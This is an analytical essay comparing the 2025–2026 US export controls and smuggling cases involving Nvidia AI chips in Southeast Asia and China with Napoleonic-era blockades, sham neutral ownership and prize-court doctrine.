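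The first reported effect was a halt to nearly all shipments. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by late November Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the suspension temporary. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

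It is too early to tell whether smugglers have found new routes. By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, and it gives some shipments already on their way another two weeks to arrive. Trade figures for December, the first full month, will not appear until January 2027. Even then, telling new transit hubs from new data centres will require inspections. The rule closes several neighbouring hubs at once, as Napoleon did in 1810, so a displacement ratio well below 1 would not be surprising.

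### Singapore's and Malaysia's own policies

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Tham reports that its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has nevertheless promised "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to get round them, and has offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. The government presents this as a matter of reputation. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes an official statement that the government does not "condone" companies using their association with Singapore to violate foreign laws.

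Some enforcement has followed these statements. BIS officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore in June 2025, after the local investigation had begun. That investigation ended with one former executive, who had given the police inaccurate information, receiving a stern warning and a ban on returning to the country. This is a mild result for a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, but Singapore can only punish breaches of Singaporean law. Wong expects the new rule to reduce transshipment and thinks the country can manage the loss. He is more concerned about the chips that companies in Singapore use themselves.

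Malaysia has changed its rules under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Later that year the government began to require permits for moving AI chips of American origin out of the country. The seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026 was an early use of this rule. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the 30 servers lacked the required authorisation and that officials would not disclose their origin or destination.

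Malaysia has responded less consistently to the November rule. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially explained the requirements. The next day, a deputy minister promised to review past chip shipments with help from customs officers (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

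On 1 December, however, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Taken literally, his position is almost the reverse of the American one, which exempts American-owned buyers from the licence requirement and applies it to everyone else.

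Johari also told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and asked the United States for a list of names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The admission is striking because it came twenty months after Washington asked for every shipment to be monitored. But the request is reasonable, since Nvidia and the server makers know their direct customers, and licence applications will now give BIS many of the same names. If BIS shares them, Malaysian customs officers could compare what a company imported with what is in its data centre.

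Malaysia has a much stronger reason to cooperate than de Graaff did. Sint Eustatius depended on transit trade, much of it forbidden. Malaysia's missing servers are worth $3 billion, far less than its nearly $100 billion of data centre investment, and the government may well give up the smuggling to protect the data centres. But it also wants Chinese investment, so it has reason to do no more than Washington demands.

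### Pressure on neutrals, then and now

The great powers of the age of sail closed hubs by force, which often led to war. Britain fought the Dutch until 1784. In 1807 it bombarded Copenhagen to keep the neutral Danish fleet out of Napoleon's hands, which made Denmark an enemy at the entrance to the Baltic. In 1810 Napoleon annexed the duchy of Oldenburg, whose ruling family was related to Tsar Alexander. The insult helped turn Russia against him, and he invaded it in 1812. The Americans occupied Amelia Island without starting a war because Spain was too weak to respond.

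Washington can withhold future chips from a transit country instead of using force. This works because data centres need new chips every few years and no other supplier offers enough equally good ones. Britain could not put the same pressure on Sint Eustatius, which could buy gunpowder from much of Europe.

But the threat first hurts lawful buyers and Nvidia's own sales. TechSpot reports that some bankers have already stopped about $500 million in credit for one Singapore company's project to serve the Chinese company ByteDance. If such losses spread to businesses with no Chinese customers, hub governments will have more reason to resist the controls, or to buy Chinese chips once they are good enough.

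Withholding new chips also does not recover those already shipped. Rodney hurt the merchants of Sint Eustatius mainly by seizing the goods in their warehouses. Moving a server out of a warehouse in Johor now requires an American licence, but the server is still there, and smugglers who were already willing to break the law can move it without one.

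## False papers and disguised buyers

Smugglers have little need to hide restricted goods if the papers show a lawful owner and destination, because the goods look the same to an inspector whether or not the shipment is legal. In 1804 the Royal Navy would generally let through American-owned Cuban sugar bound for Boston, but a British captain could seize the same sugar if a Spanish planter owned it or the ship was taking it straight to Cadiz. In 2024 an American company could sell an Nvidia server to a Singapore company without a licence, but not to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

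### Neutral flags and sham sales

A merchant ship under the French, Spanish or Dutch flag was an easy prize for the Royal Navy, so owners in those countries transferred their ships to neutrals. Many of the sales were shams in which a merchant in Prussia, Denmark or the United States became the owner on paper for a fee, while the old owner kept the profits. Such a deal needed two sets of papers, one to show British boarding parties and a private one that recorded the real bargain.

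The best-known account of the practice is James Stephen's *War in Disguise* (1805). Stephen was a London lawyer who argued prize appeals and took many of his examples from the court records. By his account, merchant ships under enemy flags had stopped crossing the Atlantic, yet sugar from the French and Spanish colonies was still reaching Europe in enormous quantities. The supposed owners were often merchants unknown before the war. One firm in Providence, Rhode Island, claimed to have bought the cargoes of five ships from the Dutch East Indies, all supposedly bound for a town with no demand for them. Dutch planters supposedly sold sugar and coffee to neutrals at prices fixed in advance, although the quality varied so much that no real buyer would have agreed to a price without seeing the goods.

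John Brown, in *The Mysteries of Neutralization* (1806), describes the firms that supplied the papers. About fifty of them worked in Emden, a Prussian port near the Dutch border. Magistrates there put their seals on affidavits without hearing anyone swear to them. Officials in nearby Papenburg certified that ships had sailed from the town with crews hired there, though perhaps neither the ships nor the crews had ever been there. Brown puts the number of foreign-owned ships under the Prussian flag at 2,000 to 3,000. The people of East Friesland, the surrounding district, actually owned about 100 ships of any size.

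Brown also prints letters that an Amsterdam firm, Willink and d'Arripe, wrote to a merchant in Emden in 1803. The firm wanted him to pose as the owner of French and Spanish goods, claim them in court if the British seized them, and keep up "a fabricated correspondence" with the firm's friends abroad. It offered him 1 percent of the value of the goods, which it said was the usual rate, and refused to pay extra if he had to fight a case.

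London underwriters insured disguised cargoes by issuing an ordinary policy on neutral property and then signing a private promise to pay even if a court found that the goods belonged to an enemy. Stephen understood that this promise cost about 1 percent on a voyage from Havana to Spain by way of the United States. If he was right, the insurers expected British courts to find enemy ownership in fewer than one in a hundred such cargoes. With the fee included, the disguise cost the owner roughly 2 percent of the value of the goods.

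Stephen and Brown wrote to persuade the British government to seize more neutral cargoes. American Foreign Relations' *The Continental System* describes Stephen as hating Napoleon and Jefferson equally. Both pamphlets tell of a shoemaker who owned 150 ships on paper, but Brown's came out three months after Stephen's, so Brown may have copied the story. Stephen also argued that American merchants were too poor to own so much cargo, but some had grown rich in the 1790s and were trading for themselves. He blamed neutral competition for the troubles of British sugar planters, but *An Inquiry* (1808), by Alexander Baring, a banker with large American interests, points out that the planters were growing far more than Britain could consume. The Amsterdam letters are better evidence than Stephen's or Brown's arguments, because their writers were haggling over a price and did not expect a British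 reader.

### The Rule of 1756, the *Polly* and the *Essex*

British captors could seize enemy property at sea, so merchants produced papers that named neutral owners. The Rule of 1756 made those papers useless in one important trade, with France's Caribbean colonies. Under the rule, neutrals could not take up in wartime a trade that was closed to them in peace, because they would be rescuing one side from the other's naval power. Before the Seven Years' War, France had let only French ships trade with these colonies, but it admitted neutral ships when the Royal Navy made the trade too dangerous for its own. British prize courts condemned the neutral ships that captors brought in, even when the owners really were neutral.

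France opened its colonies to neutrals again in 1793. Britain first ordered its captains to seize every ship carrying the colonies' produce, then in January 1794 limited the order to ships sailing directly from the French islands to Europe. Merchants responded by breaking the voyage at an American port. According to Stephen, they sent the old papers ashore or destroyed them, and replaced them with new bills of lading, invoices and customs clearances stating that the cargo had come from the United States. Some owners replaced the whole crew so that the new sailors could truthfully swear they knew of no earlier voyage. The ship could be back at sea within 48 hours.

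Judges then had to decide when a stop in America was a real import. In February 1800 Sir William Scott, the judge of the High Court of Admiralty, heard the case of the *Polly*, which had brought Spanish colonial goods to Massachusetts and was taking them on to Spain. Scott asked whether the owner had landed the cargo and paid American duties on it. The owner had evidence of both, and Scott gave the goods back.

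The owners of the *Mercury* had not taken that much trouble. A British privateer stopped the ship on its way from Havana to Charleston and let it go because its papers were in order. Soon afterwards the same privateer met it again. According to its new papers, the ship had loaded sugar in Charleston and was bound for Hamburg, but the privateer's captain recognised the cargo. The appeal judges found that the sugar had never left the ship, treated the two legs as one voyage and condemned the cargo.

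Once merchants knew what Scott had asked, they prepared their answers in advance. Landing the cargo cost little because ships in the Caribbean trade needed regular dock repairs anyway. Owners insured each leg separately so that no policy showed the whole journey. Instead of paying duties, they gave American customs officers a bond, promising to pay unless they re-exported the goods. The officers cancelled the bond when the goods left, but still certified that the owner had "paid or secured" the duties.

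The appeal judges stopped accepting this on 22 May 1805, in the case of the *Essex*. The ship had brought goods from Barcelona to Salem, Massachusetts, and was taking them on to Havana. Its owner swore he had paid or secured the duties, then admitted he had only given the usual bond. The judges condemned the ship and cargo. They did not state their grounds, and Stephen concedes that they also doubted who owned the goods. But lawyers took the ruling to mean that a brief stop in Salem could not make an illegal voyage legal.

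Sir William Grant gave fuller reasons the next year in the case of the *William*. He held that landing the goods and paying duties were only evidence of the owner's intent, and that a court could disregard them if the owner had always meant to send the cargo on. This is the doctrine of *continuous voyage*, under which courts judge a cargo by its final destination even if it stops at a neutral port.

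The stricter test made disguise more expensive. Stephen understood that insurers had raised their premiums after the decisions of 1805. But he expected the disguises to continue, because two ships in the same harbour could exchange cargoes, or an owner could pretend to sell the goods in port. He thought any rule of thumb for spotting fraud would stop working once merchants learned it.

American merchants suffered most from the doctrine, but American courts adopted it during the Civil War against British cargoes bound for the Confederacy by way of the Bahamas. In 1916 Britain moved the check to the port of origin with the *navicert*, a certificate that its officials issued for approved cargoes before they sailed. The chip controls combine the two ideas. Exporters who need a licence have to apply before they ship, and the rules apply all the way to the chips' final destination and user.

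### Allegations and guilty pleas in the chip cases

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four American cases to reach a total of about $974 million in diverted chips and servers. That total combines servers that allegedly reached China, attempted exports and, for one case, payments received. The table lists these amounts separately and adds a Taiwanese case.

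| Case | What prosecutors describe | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | A Southeast Asian company buys servers in its own name and passes them on | $2.5 billion in servers sold, at least $510 million of them alleged to have reached China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Hao Global, Texas | A shell company buys chips and misdescribes them on shipping papers | $160 million exported or attempted | Alan Hao Hsu has pleaded guilty |
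| Janford Realtor, Florida | A supposed estate agency buys chips and ships them through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; $3.89 million in payments from China | Charges filed in November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers go from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China | About $300 million | Charges announced in October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Industry employees sell servers illegally to Chinese customers | 130 B300 servers, 74 of them alleged to have entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

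In the Supermicro case, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three people of diverting hundreds of servers to Chinese customers. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, the month BIS extended its licence rules to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Converge Digest reports that the $510 million covers only servers allegedly sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion worth of servers sold. The figure doesn't show how many of the rest also went to China, so Epoch AI's assumption that at least half of the total did goes beyond the amount prosecutors have quantified.

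The buyer also had to appear to have the servers. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 of them in August 2025. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that the inspectors had seen non-working dummies and that the real machines were already in China. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, the broker Willy Sun and others allegedly swapped serial-number stickers. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Like the replacement crews of the 1790s, the dummies let an honest witness give a false account without knowing it.

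Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, among other charges, and has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. His plea does not prove the charges against Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder, who denies them, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. It also does not prove those against Steven Chang, a former manager who is still at large. Supermicro itself is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states.

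Dennis reports that Hao Global shipped Nvidia chips labelled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". A false label is a cruder disguise than a false buyer because an officer who opens the box may detect it, as Malaysian customs officers did at Kuala Lumpur airport. In a separate Los Angeles case, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so the documents appeared valid when the goods left.

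In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung call a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in the scheme, and the nine defendants include Supermicro employees, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. If the allegations are true, some of the people best placed to recognise a false order were helping to arrange one, much as magistrates in Emden sold the papers they were supposed to vouch for.

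In the American cases, most of the hardware by value travelled as ordinary freight with plausible documents, as one would expect from the age of sail. But prosecutors build their cases from invoices, messages and bank transfers, so they are more likely to find a scheme that runs on paperwork than a traveller with a few chips in a suitcase. False papers are therefore probably somewhat less dominant than the cases suggest.

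### Megaspeed's change of owner

Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company whose missing chips strongly affect estimates of leakage, denies smuggling, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Whatever it finds, the public record already shows that the chip rules depend heavily on who owns a company.

McGuire reports that about three weeks after the October 2023 rule came out, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by one of its executives to a newly registered company in Singapore. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. The Chinese company Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to pay for its chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company.

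A prize judge would have considered the timing. British courts accepted the sale of an enemy ship to a neutral in wartime, but they looked for signs that the seller had kept an interest, such as a right to take the ship back after the war. French law was stricter and did not recognise sales made after a war had begun. The American test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and a new registration can change the apparent answer within days. A British judge would have wanted to know who controlled Megaspeed after the sale and who stood to profit from it. The published evidence doesn't settle either point.

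There is also a plausible innocent explanation. Renting computing power abroad to a company like Alibaba was legal at the time, so someone could have set up Megaspeed to do that. Rapid growth on borrowed money is not suspicious in itself for a small cloud company. CoreWeave, an American company that began by mining cryptocurrency, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in August 2023, though unlike Megaspeed it had customers and experience by then.

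Nvidia tried to check where the chips had gone, but Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some of its inspections. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, so the boxes alone proved little. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to.

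That was in June 2025. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before. Nvidia says that the block was voluntary and that Megaspeed was not the subject of an "is informed" letter, a formal notice from BIS that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat in the House, wants to know why the administration did not share its concerns with Nvidia. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and did not tell Nvidia, they share the blame for what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed in the meantime.

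The block covered only Nvidia, and McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

In his testimony, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. He denied that Nvidia had broken any export control law or knowingly diverted chips. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating.

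Some of Huang's answers had changed within the week. In a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company, according to a summary by the Republican majority, which chose what to include. Two days later, he told the Senate that the blocked inspections were the background to the decision to stop selling. Preparing for the hearing may have refreshed his memory, but nobody outside Nvidia can yet say what the company knew when it made its largest sales.

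### What a prize judge could see and a licence officer cannot

A prize court had the ship, cargo, papers and crew in port. Court officers asked the sailors a standard set of questions, and a judge could consider whether the goods suited the market they were supposedly bound for. The owner had to show why the cargo should be returned, and if the evidence was doubtful, the judge could hold it for months while the owner sent to America for further proof.

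Even so, judges often returned cargoes on thin evidence. In an 1802 case, a ship sailing from Philadelphia to Havana was carrying Spanish goods, mostly nails for sugar boxes, which only the Spanish colonies used. The court returned the cargo because the owner could show that someone had tried to sell it in Philadelphia. Stephen complained that claimants never ran short of affidavits. Having the ship in port helped, but judges could not determine from it what the owner had intended.

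A licence officer in Washington has an application, a contract and a statement of who will use the chips. Officers did not have even these documents for most of the sales in the chip cases, because servers for Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence until November 2026. An officer who wrongly approves an application cannot recall the goods. The officer can request a later visit to the buyer, with the local government's permission, but the Supermicro indictment describes how a buyer might prepare for such a visit.

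Licensing has advantages of its own. The Royal Navy could bring in only the ships it happened to meet, whereas a licence requirement applies to every declared sale. An officer can also compare applications from different sellers before anything leaves the factory. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to make the case, as a claimant did in 1805. The officer could also ask, as Stephen did, whether a business of this size could really want and pay for so much. For a data centre, that means asking about its customers, lenders and electricity supply. A smuggler can fake some of this, but hiring a building with enough power for 10,000 servers costs far more than registering a company. Checks on the chips' location could eventually give officers evidence closer to what a prize court had when the captured ship was in port.

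Both kinds of test burden honest traders. Brown observed that British captains kept detaining real Prussian ships because they could not tell them from the disguised ones, and that the real ships' owners blamed the navy rather than the forgers in Emden. Malaysian data centre companies with no Chinese customers were in much the same position in November 2026, when Nvidia's partners stopped filling their orders.

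### "Our customers' customers' customer"

Chip companies say they cannot track a product after several resales. Huang told the senators that the smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia has no contract with companies that buy its chips inside resold servers, and no legal right to enter their warehouses. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, even the company that made the servers, which had its own compliance team, could not tell from a count of 2,107 machines that the real ones were gone.

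Critics answer that Nvidia could have noticed Megaspeed without following every chip. McGuire calls the affair "a massive compliance failure" and asks whether Nvidia ignored warning signs, including Megaspeed's hurried change of owner and its lack of money, customers and experience. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott asks whether companies like Nvidia can hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

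Nvidia's defence is fairly strong for a server that changed hands three times and much weaker for Megaspeed, which it had certified itself. American export regulations also define knowledge more broadly than the word "knowingly" suggests. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. To make that case against Nvidia, they would have to show what its staff saw in Megaspeed's accounts and ownership papers, and when, not just that Megaspeed's balance sheet was thin.

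McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. Each company knows whom it sold to, so an agency that collected all their records could trace many chips further than any single seller can, though not past a buyer who lied.

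## Licences, exemptions and reversals: the gaps governments make

Governments let some restricted goods through openly by licensing particular sales, writing exemptions into their rules or changing the rules altogether. This trade is legal, so it is not leakage, but it can weaken a ban just as much because a licensed chip computes as fast as a smuggled one. A licence for 1,000 chips leaves the rival better supplied unless it reduces smuggling by at least 1,000 chips.

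### Napoleon's licences and the decrees of 1810

From 1809 Napoleon licensed French merchants to trade with Britain, the country his Berlin Decree had tried to isolate, because he needed the money. French customs revenue fell from 51 million francs in 1806 to 11.5 million in 1809, according to extracts from Andrew Roberts's biography of him, posted on Isegoria. His empire also could not make everything it needed. In 1807 the authorities in Hamburg and nearby towns had to supply his army with 200,000 pairs of shoes and 50,000 greatcoats, and bought them from British manufacturers under special licences.

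The oddest exception was for food. When Britain had a poor harvest in 1809, Napoleon let French farmers sell it grain at a high price rather than try to worsen the shortage. He expected the sales to drain Britain's reserves of gold and silver. Roberts writes that 74 percent of the wheat Britain imported that year came from France.

In July 1810 Napoleon decreed that no ship could leave a French port for a foreign port without a licence he had signed himself. The Trianon tariff of 5 August let in colonial goods for a duty, which was 300 francs per 100 kilograms on raw sugar and 400 on coffee. The Fontainebleau decree of 18 October ordered officers to burn British manufactured goods in public and set up special customs courts to try smugglers. French factories competed with British cloth but not with Caribbean coffee. By the end of the year, the system was raising revenue and protecting French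 industry at least as much as it was attacking Britain.

Napoleon expected his allies to adopt both the tariff and the burnings, but he gave most of the licences to French merchants. Russian nobles had lived partly by selling timber, hemp and grain to Britain, and Tsar Alexander complained that France was carrying on the trade it asked Russia to give up. In the autumn of 1810, Napoleon pressed him to confiscate hundreds of neutral ships carrying British goods in the Baltic. Alexander refused, and on 31 December he issued a tariff that favoured neutral ships and put heavy duties on French luxuries.

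Merchants who could not get a licence from Paris could often bribe local officials for an exception. Roberts writes that French customs officers would return part of a captured cargo for a bribe. The best-known case is Louis de Bourrienne, a school friend and former secretary of Napoleon's who became French envoy in Hamburg in 1805. Bourrienne, who ordered the British greatcoats, also took bribes from merchants to relax the ban. Napoleon believed that he had made millions of francs this way and recalled him in disgrace at the end of 1810. Coffee reached Hamburg whether merchants paid a licence fee to the treasury or a bribe to the envoy.

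Britain licensed trade with its enemy on an even larger scale. By Heckscher's count, ministers issued about 2,600 licences in 1807 and more than 18,000 in 1810. They wanted to buy grain and naval stores from the Baltic and to sell British cloth. A typical licence protected a ship flying any flag except the French from the Royal Navy. The navy still seized neutral ships that traded without a licence, and American merchants concluded that Britain was using its blockade to take over their business.

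### Jefferson's exemptions and the end of the embargo

The Embargo Act needed exceptions from the start. Congress left the coastal trade open because closing it would have cut off whole towns, but a captain on a coastal voyage could sail to the West Indies and blame a storm. Jefferson also let merchants send out nearly 600 ships to bring home property they owned abroad.

New England did not grow enough wheat, so Jefferson let state governors certify how much flour their states needed from the South. James Sullivan, the governor of Massachusetts, feared riots and had approved nearly 50,000 barrels by mid-July 1808. Jefferson later complained that people were openly buying and selling Sullivan's certificates.

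That summer Jefferson allowed a ship owned by the fur trader John Jacob Astor to sail to Canton with a Chinese passenger, Punqua Wingchong. Jefferson took him for a mandarin with urgent family business at home, but had no good way to check who he was. Rival merchants protested that the passenger was an impostor, but the ship sailed anyway and reportedly returned with a $200,000 profit.

Albert Gallatin, the treasury secretary, had disliked the embargo from the beginning but had to enforce it. In July 1808 he told Jefferson that Congress must either give the executive "the most arbitrary powers" and enough force to use them, or abandon the policy. He wanted to bar ships from moving without permission and to let collectors seize goods on suspicion. The Enforcement Act of January 1809 gave him much of this. Coastal shippers had to post a bond of six times the value of the ship and cargo, and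 the president could use the militia against smugglers.

By then the embargo had lost much of its support. In May 1808 William Johnson, a Supreme Court justice whom Jefferson had appointed, ruled that the president could not order the collector in Charleston to detain a ship, because the law left that decision to the collector. In August smugglers from Lake Champlain killed three men in a fight near Burlington, Vermont. Massachusetts juries often refused to convict, and early in 1809 the state's legislature declared that the Enforcement Act did not legally bind its citizens. Within weeks Congress ended the embargo and reopened trade with every country except Britain and France, which meant a captain could clear for a neutral port and go on to Liverpool.

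Gallatin probably did face a real choice. Without the new powers, the exceptions would have kept growing, but those powers used up what was left of the public's patience.

### The H20 and the H200

American chip policy reversed faster than Jefferson's. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, promised licences for it in July, and announced in August that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that officials had published no regulation for this arrangement and that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter. In the next quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, H20 sales were only about $50 million because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China.

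President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the January 2026 rule set the terms. Chinese buyers together could receive at most half as many H200s as American customers bought, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. The government takes its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. They may be sent this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

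On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

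An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. Far fewer chips arrived than were approved, but if all of them had arrived, they would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies apply to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approves | 879,000 |
| Owners store in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
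| Major internet companies on the mainland obtain | About 10,000 H200s each, for several companies |

The Hong Kong figure, which comes from two people who spoke to Reuters, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $12 billion. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*), so few of them can have been there before the summer. Perhaps Nvidia has yet to book some of the sales, or the sources gave too high a number.

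Critics say BIS approved the sales too easily. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. McGuire told Reuters that more than 30 percent of the chips had gone to companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD do account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips, or 31 percent, but these figures count approvals, not deliveries. The Commerce Department responds that applicants must meet extra security requirements before it considers a case on its merits.

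One approval recalls Astor's mandarin. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted investment firm. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a second approved buyer with an empty office, and receptionists at the two buildings did not recognise the companies' names. The empty offices suggest that nobody visited before approving the sales, although a visit is one of the cheaper checks available. They don't prove that the companies are fronts.

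Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer sending licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200 and H20, to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne. The licensing rule remains in force, so sales could resume.

Like Napoleon, the US government asks its partners to give up sales that it licenses for its own companies. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China, and in November it told Malaysian companies that they would need licences for their chips. Chatham House calls the combination of looser White House rules and tighter bills in Congress "the worst of both worlds", because the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it.

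### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

A Chinese-owned company in California can buy restricted Nvidia chips without a licence, because American export controls apply when goods leave the country or change hands abroad. Similarly, under Jefferson's embargo anyone could buy flour in Boston, but shipping it abroad was a crime.

McGuire calls this a loophole and gives the example of Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate and a main supplier of Megaspeed. Such cases may be fairly common. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

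As of 5 December 2026 the domestic sale was still legal. The November rule makes the next step harder, because shipping the chips on to Malaysia or Singapore now requires a licence. The exemption for American buyers should not cover a foreign-owned company, since it depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. But officials would have to know who the ultimate parent is, and a buyer registered in the United States might well conceal it if its owner is willing to wait.

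BIS opened another gap when it suspended the AI Diffusion Rule. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that the suspension had let Chinese companies buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. During that time, buyers did not need forged documents to get those components. The November rule restored several of the missing requirements.

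### Beijing's import limits

Selling an H200 to a buyer in Shenzhen requires permission from the American and Chinese governments, much as shipping French wine to London in 1810 required a French and a British licence. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies want the chips, but Beijing has been sparing with its permission.

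Prices on the mainland suggest that the limits are reducing supply. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement notice in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. A seller's quote for an eight-chip server was about three times the price a year earlier. One notice and one quote are thin evidence, and a general shortage of chips could also have raised prices. But hundreds of thousands of H200s are apparently sitting in Hong Kong, so Beijing's own policy is probably causing at least part of the scarcity.

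This makes the American controls harder to judge. If Chinese companies trained weaker models in late 2026 because they lacked H200s, Chinese officials would be partly responsible.

### Revenue or strategy

Licensing can look like a government weakening its own controls for money. Twenty-five percent of $2.4 billion is $600 million, so one quarter's sales may have brought in almost five times the annual budget of BIS's enforcement unit. A government may also be tempted to use controls as leverage in negotiations. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters quote Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in talks with China. In July 2026 Meeks noted that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to one of its control lists since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than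 a decade.

Defenders of licensing argue that if Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they have less reason to pay for worse Chinese ones, so Chinese chipmakers lose the customers who would fund their improvement. Lewis, in *H200*, lists earlier American controls that he thinks created foreign rivals. European satellite makers built their own components and advertised satellites free of American restrictions. Turkey developed successful military drones after the United States refused to sell it any. American software companies were losing ground abroad until the government eased its limits on encryption in 1999, after which they came to dominate the market.

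Lewis chose cases that went wrong, so his list has the same weakness as a history of smuggling. He concedes a few successes, such as controls on the know-how behind parts of military jet engines. His examples also do not show how much sooner the rivals appeared because of the controls, since Turkey, for instance, might have built drones anyway.

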